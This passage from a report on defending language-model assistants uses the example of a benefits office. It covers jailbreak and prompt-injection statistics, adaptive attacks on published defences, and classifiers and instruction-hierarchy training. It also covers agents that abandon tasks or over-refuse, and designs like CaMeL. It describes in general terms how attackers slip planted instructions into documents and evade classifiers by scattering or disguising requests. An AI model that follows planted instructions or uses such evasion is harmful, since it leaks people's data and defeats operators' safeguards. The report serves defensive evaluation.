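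Arena's results show how large this effect can be. Each model received every request five times with the same wording. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs. If every request had the same chance of success, the model would have complied at least once with about 95% of them, but 凤凰网科技 reports 68.3%. Across all 15 models, the average rose from about 15% for one run to 28.8% for five. The same assumption would give 56%, but part of that difference comes from averaging over models with very different compliance rates.

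The formula can also give too low a figure. An attacker who learns from each refusal will have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and one who would be satisfied with any of the ten requests needs only the one the system refuses least reliably. Scoring errors also accumulate, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers will report at least one false success in 63% of series of 100 attempts. An operator who closes accounts after repeated refusals, however, leaves the attacker fewer attempts. The 76% is best read as a warning about persistence, because the true figure for a given attacker could be well above or below it.

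Testers can do better than the formula if they record results separately for each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that succeed at least once in $n$ attempts, they estimate the share for a larger number of attempts $N$ as

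$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. A small $a$ means that many do, so extra attempts gain little. Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. With $a = 0.3$, about 70% should succeed within 1,000. If all requests had the same chance, the figure would be above 99%.

When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict results for 1,000, their estimates were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simpler method. The estimates apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a new model needs new measurements. Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works better with one attempt may not work better with many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method started behind another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

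Some comparisons between attacks have been badly misleading because the methods had different numbers of attempts. In a case that Chouldechova and colleagues analyse, the inventors of an attack reported success on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival method. Their own method could choose the best of 392 answers to each request, while the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The researchers also repeated the unmodified requests from Chu and others' evaluation 50 times each on an older Llama 2 model, with a setting that made its answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of requests, not far from the 88% reported for the best of 17 attack methods in the original evaluation, though the two teams used different judges. An attack should therefore have to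 outperform plain repetition before anyone calls it effective, and the office should test with the randomness setting that its product uses.

Accurate reports of the same results can sound alarming or reassuring. In the spring 2025 agent competition, Gray Swan (2025) counted successes in about 3.4% of attempts. Andy Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, described the results as one violation in every 25 chats and as a 100% attack success rate. The 100% figure is presumably the share of agents that were broken at least once. This is the right measure for deciding whether a guarantee exists, but a poor one for comparing two products.

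Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If none of $n$ independent attempts works, the rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate all $n$ attempts would fail about 5% of the time. After 300 failed attempts at one goal, the benefits office could say with reasonable confidence that the rate for such attempts is below 1%. Even so, up to about ten in a thousand doctored letters could succeed. The estimate also applies only to attackers like the testers, and a better attacker may succeed much more often.

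### Testing against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, mainly studies how researchers evaluate defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran new attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

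The original evaluations had typically used either a fixed collection of known attacks or a general search method with a small budget and no adjustment to the defence. A fixed collection can show that a defence stops attacks that worked against an earlier system, but it contains nothing designed to get around that defence. The team instead chose the approach most likely to succeed against each defence, used plenty of computing power, and revised its attempts in response to the results. Two defences that rely on careful arrangement of the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

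In an online competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against one of these two defences and 178 against the other. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario the team set them, while the fixed attack succeeded in none. The researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks had defeated the defence and not merely fooled the scoring.

One could object that few real attackers have such resources, or would choose the best of several methods for each target. The team replies that it wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break, and that if a defence can be broken in a day on ordinary rented hardware, it should not count as secure in the way encryption is. That standard is fair for a claim of near-zero risk, but less helpful to an office deciding whether a cheap defence is worth having, since even a breakable one may stop careless attackers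 and force the rest to use more resources.

The 12 results are not a sound basis for ranking the defences, because the team tested each defence largely under the conditions of its original paper and says that the figures are not necessarily comparable. Adaptive attacks can also disprove a claim that a defence is robust but cannot prove it, since an attack may fail only because the attackers lacked skill or time.

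An adaptive test can be simple. The benefits office could explain its defences to two experienced testers, show them the outcome of every attempt and let them change their approach. After each repair, the same people should try again, since they know the system best. If most of their successful attacks come in the first hour, the defence is weak. If they are still succeeding at a steady rate on the last day, the test was too short to show how many successful attacks remain. A supplier who quotes a near-zero rate of successful attacks should be able to say whether its testers knew about the defence and could revise their attacks. If it can't, it has probably measured resistance only to attacks that were already known.

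### Leaderboards in late 2026

Public rankings now cover many of the models an office might buy. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the first results of one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. As its measure of security, it estimated how many dollars an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

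Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. The cost therefore differs more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models, a gap too large to be an accident of scoring.

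These prices apply to an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and warns that its results do not certify that a system is secure. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests safeguards with leading AI companies, reports that the team had succeeded against every frontier model it had tried, although the work had become much harder.

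Gray Swan's tracker expresses security as the chance that a model yields to one attempt. In early December 2026 it covered 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological misuse, which include both single messages and longer conversations. These are its results for three models released in November:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
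| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend on who took part. The tracker's competition statistics list 4,508 participants, only 1,179 of whom succeeded at least once, so the same model would look weaker if experts had made more of the attempts.

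*Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same kind. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common attack techniques. The index averages the two abilities, with more weight on refusal. An over-cautious model and a slightly careless one could therefore score similarly, so it helps buyers to look at the two rates separately.

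Nobody can convert one of these scales into another:

| Ranking | What the number measures | Better result | How the models run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Higher | Four leading models, under identical conditions |
| Gray Swan's misuse tests | Chance of success within one attempt | Lower | 54 models, on private test items |
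| Artificial Analysis index | Weighted mean of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Higher | Closed models through their developers' services, open models without safety classifiers |
| Arena's ranking | Share of runs in which an agent helped with a dangerous request | Lower | 15 open models with tools, cut off from the internet |

The same model could have an attack success rate of 1.4% and a price above $14,000 for finding a single attack that works on three quarters of all requests. At 1.4%, an attacker would need about 71 independent attempts on average to get one harmful answer, which might cost very little. Finding the broader attack is far harder, and a model can resist it well while still occasionally giving harmful answers to individual requests.

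Resistance to jailbreaks also doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, but in the indirect prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic quoted the same month, attackers succeeded against it ten times as often as against Claude Opus 5. The prompt injection result matters more for an office that uses a model to read letters from strangers.

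Artificial Analysis tests open models without safety classifiers because a determined attacker could download the model and run it that way. This is sensible for judging what criminals could do with the model, but its index does not measure the protection an office would have if it ran the same model behind a classifier. It tests closed models with whatever protection their developers add to the service, so the index compares some models with filters to others without.

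A large gap within one ranking is good evidence for preferring one model to another, because the conditions are much the same. The benefits office could use the rankings to discard the weakest candidates before testing the rest in its own system. Even the best score would not settle the office's main worry, because Artificial Analysis deliberately left out areas that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. Whether the assistant may reveal an address depends on who is asking, and the office can only find out whether the assistant gets that right by testing it with the office's own access rules.

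## Making the model less likely to comply

When the benefits office's testers find a planted instruction that works, the quickest response is to change how the software assembles the prompt. Switching to a model with better training takes longer, and a safety classifier adds some processing to every enquiry. Each measure makes an attack less likely to succeed but not impossible, so the office needs to know how much protection each would give and how many legitimate enquiries it would disrupt.

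### Marking untrusted text and repeating the task

The application builder controls both of these methods. The software marks untrusted text, such as an uploaded letter, by putting delimiters around it, and the system prompt instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. The software repeats the task by adding the user's request again after the letter, so that the model reads it last. Either change makes the intended answer more probable, but the model can still follow instructions in the letter.

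*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Across five kinds of planted text, attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases with no protection, 29.1% with marking and 17.1% with repetition. Marking made almost no difference when the planted text imitated the prompt's formatting, while repetition cut the success of those attacks from 46.2% to 17.4%. Neither method had much effect on the agent's normal work. Without an attack, the agent completed 61.9% of its tasks unprotected, 57.7% with marking and 60.8% with repetition. An average office task took 4.4 seconds unprotected and 4.7 or 5.2 seconds with protection, depending on the method.

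A more resistant model may gain nothing from such additions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, that repeating the higher-ranking instruction made GPT-5-Mini more resistant with a slight loss of ability. After they trained the model to rank instructions, additions of this kind brought small gains in resistance but a larger loss of ability, and some made the model less resistant. The office should therefore retest its prompt arrangement whenever it changes models.

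Marking suits documents better than chat, because in a jailbreak the user's whole message may be the attack. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested marking in chat, along with a safety reminder placed after the message. The tests used 300 harmful requests, first with fixed wording and then with an attacker model that could make up to ten attempts at each request.

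| Protection | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed → ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed → ten attempts | Harmless requests refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 47.7% | 9.6%, 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% → 60.3% | 8.0% → 16.3% | 10.8%, 22.8% |
| Marking | 20.3% → 56.7% | 7.0% → 31.3% | 12.4%, 13.6% |
| Both, plus a check on the answer | 9.7% → 45.0% | 4.0% → 11.7% | 19.6%, 25.6% |

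On Llama, the reminder and marking seemed equally effective against the fixed prompts, but the persistent attacker beat marking almost twice as often as it beat the reminder. The attacker gained mostly from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, it defeated the combined protection on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't, so vaguer refusals would do little to stop it.

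Two protections that rely on the same thing add little to each other. Marking and the reminder both depend on the model following an extra instruction while it reads the attacker's text, and adding the reminder to marking lowered the attack success rate on Qwen only from 20.3% to 18.3%. The check on the answer brought it down to 9.7%. In this check, the same model judges its answer in a fresh prompt, without the attacker's message, and gives a one-word verdict. This takes far less computation than writing the answer, but it fails when the model can't recognise its own output as harmful.

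The harmless requests in the table resemble harmful ones by design, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute most of the wrong refusals to the changes in the prompt and suggest that a less burdensome arrangement may be possible. Their counts support that attribution for Llama, where the check on the answer caused only four of the 64 wrong refusals. On Qwen the check caused 16 of 49, but the unprotected model already refused 24, so the check accounts for most of the increase of 25.

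### Training a model to rank instructions

Training a model to rank instructions by source requires changing its weights. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, so the office can only choose among the models developers offer. The approach is attractive because jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and prompt injection can all be seen as one failure, in which an instruction from a lower-ranked source leads the model to violate one from a higher-ranked source (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026).

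Guo and colleagues rank the sources as system, developer, user and tool. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of answers that the higher sources still allow, and $C_i$ the set that the next source's instructions allow. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At the benefits office, the first rule might exclude every reply that contains another person's record. A claimant then asks for a reply in Ukrainian. This is compatible with the rule, so the allowed replies narrow to those in Ukrainian. If an uploaded letter contains an instruction to give a neighbour's address, none of the remaining replies can satisfy it, and the model should ignore that instruction.

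This rule only settles conflicts. If the letter instead contains a request to recommend a certain law firm, and no higher-priority instruction forbids it, the rule allows the letter to influence the reply. The office's system prompt should therefore state explicitly that uploaded text never counts as instructions.

Each training exercise pairs a high-ranking instruction, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN, with a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. A second model, which has no safeguards, writes a conflicting message from a lower-ranking source, tries it on the model in training and revises it up to a fixed limit. The model in training then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the passing answers more likely. A program scores the answers because a model in training can learn to exploit a grading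 model's mistakes.

A model could also pass many such exercises by refusing whenever a password comes up. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's average score on tests for needless refusal dropped from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average resistance across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model and offered a shared bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer reduced their success rate to 7.1%.

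The training adds no step when the model is in use, but it lowered the model's scores on some tests. The model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed.

On OpenAI's own fixed collection of injection attacks, the trained model's resistance rose from 44% to 100%. The perfect score should not reassure a buyer much, because resistance on a public test that includes injections rose only from 88% to 91%, and when the researchers trained another model to attack the trained one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising. He and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by an earlier method. An attacker allowed up to 248 attempts per task hijacked it on 37 of 40 tasks. If a supplier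 says that a model "follows an instruction hierarchy", the office still needs the test results, because the phrase describes only a training goal.

### Training on known attacks

A developer can also train an agent on attacks that have worked. An automated attacker tries planted texts on the agent in a test environment, and the developer trains the agent to complete the user's task despite the ones that succeed. An organisation that runs an open model could do this itself if it had the staff and computing power.

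In November 2026, He et al. tested whether collecting more successful attacks gives a model better training material. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on more tasks and collected more attacks (7,132 on Qwen3-4B, against 4,282 for RL-Hammer). The researchers trained separate copies of each model on each tool's attacks, then attacked the copies with three methods not used in the training. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. Its last column is for a third tool, which the researchers built to find more varied attacks.

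| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's haul | PISmith's larger haul | Varied haul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of good examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger set of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups. However, only the first row shows a big gap, and differences of one or two tasks out of 40 could easily be chance. Both agents in each comparison had also been trained. As Zorz points out, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so even the weaker Qwen agent was better than an untrained one. The results suggest that thousands of extra attacks brought no reliable benefit and may have done harm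 in one case.

Near-duplicates are the likely reason. The attack tools learn by reward, and they earn as much for reusing a trick as for finding a new one. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick in task after task. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

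Suppose one training set contains 7,000 attacks based on three tricks, and another contains 4,000 based on the same three tricks and three more. An agent trained on the first set gets more than 2,000 examples of each of its three tricks, but none of the other three. It may become very good at resisting the tricks it was trained on and remain vulnerable to the others.

To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model identify the tricks in each tool's attacks and rate, from 0 to 1, how well those tricks accounted for a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The third tool, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use an unfamiliar trick, reached about 0.60. Its set of attacks was also the largest, at 8,299, and produced the most resistant agent in every row of the table. A large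 set therefore does no harm if the attacks in it differ. But nobody has compared the ratings with human judgements, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety explains the whole gap.

This kind of training can also make an agent less useful, because the agent can avoid attacks by abandoning the task whenever the data looks suspicious. Imitation training on attacks collected with RL-Hammer and PISmith cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to about 16%. PIPETTE's own training method has the agent check whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens, so the agent can learn which part of an attempt went wrong. With this method, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, and the added reasoning changed Qwen3-4B's average time per task by less than a second.

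Attackers with about 250 attempts per task still hijacked the resulting agents on up to four of the 40 tasks. They used a small model to write the attacks, so attackers with a stronger model might do better. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive injection attacks in programming tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. These rates describe finished models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks.

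When a supplier says it trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, the office can ask how many distinct techniques those attacks covered and how the agent performed against techniques left out of training.

### Detectors for planted instructions

An application builder who can't retrain the model can put a safety classifier in front of it. For planted instructions, the classifier reads each document or tool result before it enters the prompt. He and colleagues compared several detectors with their own trained agent, again on Qwen3-4B:

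| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack | Seconds per office task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | 4.4 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | 5.1 |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 5.6 |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% | 43.8 |
| Agent trained with PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% | 4.6 |

When the detectors flag a document, they discard all of it, and the agent loses the information it needed for the task. At the benefits office, the tenant whose landlord hid a sentence in her letter would get no help with it, although she did nothing wrong. Staff should therefore receive flagged documents, so that someone still deals with the enquiry.

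The averages also combine results that varied widely by kind of attack. PromptGuard stopped every attack of two kinds but let through 31.2% of another. The attacks were fixed rather than adaptive.

### Classifiers for harmful content

Model developers run their own classifiers to catch jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first public version, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and used it to generate artificial training examples. It could cover a new danger by changing the list and generating more examples.

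Attackers found they could get past the two classifiers by scattering a request through a long harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had one classifier read the answer as the model wrote it, together with the conversation.

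Running a large classifier on everything is expensive, so their final system works in two stages. As the model writes token $t$, a probe, which is a very small classifier, multiplies the model's internal activity $a_t$ by learned weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b.$$

The model has already computed $a_t$, so this costs almost nothing. The software keeps a running average of $z_t$, which prevents one odd token from setting off an alarm. If the average passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the software combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

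$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

With a nearly free probe and $f = 0.055$, the larger classifier has to read only about one exchange in 18.

The researchers paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a bypass as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

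| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses found | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

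The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in resistance is less certain because it rests on very few bypasses. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The paper also compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system, but the improvement is much smaller in a direct comparison with a newer version of that system. Some of the refused requests presumably deserved refusal, so honest users have even fewer requests refused than the rate suggests.

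Refusals are much more common in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic divides such requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. It sets its classifiers to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Widening this "safety margin" catches more attacks that barely pass as harmless, but also causes more wrong refusals. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards at launch triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many requests and the safeguards covered more subjects.

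When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user gets some help, but may not get the quality they paid for. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures showing that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower on a programming test than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. The score was lower because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. An assessor should therefore test every model that can answer.

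### Costly to bypass, but without a guarantee

Supporters of layered classifiers can point to how much work a bypass now takes. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The one serious bypass took 30 hours to find. FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 at more than $14,000. A disguise that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%.

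Anthropic relies on this protection commercially. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, and that safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone.

Sceptics reply that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong, as the tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* showed. They add that Ball and colleagues' proof rules out a general guarantee from a filter much faster than the model. The record of the new classifiers also supports the sceptics, since experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small classifier followed by a larger one. This took considerable effort and automated tools.

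When later protections apply only to requests that a first-stage filter flags, they also miss whatever the filter misses. Bayoumi and colleagues originally used this design. Their classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the researchers removed it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Even at that rate, an attacker who keeps trying may get through.

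Both sides are right, and which argument matters more depends on what the attacker needs. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, and each one gives the classifier another chance to intervene. If each of eight answers had an independent 50% chance of getting through, all eight would get through only 0.4% of the time. A universal jailbreak raises those odds but takes a long time to find. Making attacks take more time and effort is therefore very useful against this threat.

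A landlord who wants a neighbour's address from the benefits office needs to succeed only once. A detector might catch the instruction in the landlord's letter, and a well-trained model might ignore it. If both fail, a classifier trained on weapons or hacking would not flag the reply, because benefits offices routinely write street addresses and nothing in the wording shows that this one is a leak.

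## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Suppose the landlord's letter gets past the detector, the model follows the instruction hidden in it, and the classifier passes the reply. Whether the neighbour's address leaves the office then depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. If the session has no permission to open the neighbour's file, the database engine will reject the request, however the letter is worded.

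### Planning for attacks that succeed

The National Cyber Security Centre's advice starts from the same assumption. Because models can't reliably separate instructions from data, David C recommends treating the model as a confused deputy whose weakness can't be fully fixed, and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage. Most of the protection should come from fixed rules that don't rely on a model. Filters that block known phrases are a poor substitute, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

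David C still thinks that marking untrusted text and similar measures can make attacks harder, but warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the Centre later advised organisations to give an agent the least access it needs for the shortest time, and not to deploy one whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain.

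### Lowering privileges to the writer's

David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Let $A(w)$ be the set of actions that the benefits office would let writer $w$ take. If the prompt contains text by writers $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the model may then take only the actions in

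$$A(w_1) \cap A(w_2) \cap \dots \cap A(w_n).$$

A logged-in tenant may see her own file, and her landlord may see no files. Once the landlord's letter is in the prompt, the assistant has only the permissions that both of them share, so it can't look anything up. It can't fetch a neighbour's address even if it follows every instruction in the letter.

The assistant can't fetch the tenant's own claim either, which may be what she asked for. Case files are a bigger problem. They contain the words of doctors, employers and former partners, so the assistant would lose nearly every privilege by opening one. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

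Splitting the work between two models allows some tasks that need both tools and untrusted text. In a design that Willison proposed in 2023, one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. The first can tell the software to display the second's summary without seeing it. However, the second model may still extract a false email address from a letter, and the first would then send a private document to that address without having seen it.

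### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", closes that gap. Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Suppose a tenant uploads her landlord's letter and asks the benefits office's assistant to compare the rent in it with the rent on file and, if they differ, to email the landlord for confirmation. With CaMeL, the assistant would proceed as follows:

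1. A planning model reads the tenant's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program extracts the rent and the landlord's email address from the letter, looks up the rent on file, compares the two figures, and sends an email if they differ.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the letter, it calls a second model that has no tools and must answer in a set format, here a number and an email address.
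3. The interpreter stores these answers as variables. The planning model can refer to them by name but never sees what they contain, so nothing in the letter can add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the system's name.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the office's policies. The email address came from the letter, so unless it is also in the office's records, the interpreter blocks the email or asks a person to approve it.

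The labels have to follow the data through every calculation. If the program computes a value $v$ from $x_1, \dots, x_k$, a cautious rule is

$$\mathrm{sources}(v) = \bigcup_i \mathrm{sources}(x_i), \qquad \mathrm{readers}(v) = \bigcap_i \mathrm{readers}(x_i).$$

The landlord is allowed to read the rent in his own letter, but not the rent in the tenant's file. An email that quotes both figures may go only to people allowed to read both, so the interpreter would block it even if the landlord's address were genuine. An email that quotes only the figure from his letter could be sent to him.

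A sentence hidden in the letter can still make the second model misreport the rent. This can affect whether the email is sent, because the program uses that figure to decide. The hidden sentence can't make the assistant open the neighbour's file, because the program has no step that opens it.

CaMeL's separation protects much less against a hostile user, because the planning model is supposed to follow the user's request. If someone asks for a neighbour's file, the model may write a program that looks it up, and only the office's policies and database permissions would then stop the lookup. An office that takes enquiries from anyone would therefore need those permissions as well as CaMeL.

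### The price of a fixed plan

CaMeL's developers write, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support the claim about security, but they also show how much less ordinary work an agent can complete. *SecureClaw* (2026) uses AgentDojo's full set of tasks to compare CaMeL with Progent, which controls which tools an agent may use at each point, and with the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw.

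| System | Successful attacks, of 629 | Tasks completed under attack, of 629 | Tasks completed without attack, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 356 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 337 | 59 |

CaMeL's count was zero because, by design, its planning model never reads the planted text. But its agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks as the other two. The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt the rival systems to their test, which may have affected the counts.

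Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with 949 attacked tasks per model, it lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, though the test used a fixed set of attacks.

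These figures depend heavily on whether an agent can plan a task before it sees any data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan and to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but lets a second check approve departures from it, completed 30.0% of the tasks and let through 0.8% of attacks.

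Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. In ordinary use, a person could read the first result and make a second request. This would restore some of the lost usefulness and let the person decide which instructions in the data to follow.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. Plans are much longer when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model must allow for everything that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls per plan for such agents, compared with five on AgentDojo.

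The benefits office would probably lose less than these averages suggest. Most of its enquiries follow a few patterns, so the assistant's designers can write the plans themselves and test them in advance. But a claimant who uploads a tribunal's decision and asks the assistant to do whatever the decision requires would have to wait for a member of staff.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

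| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
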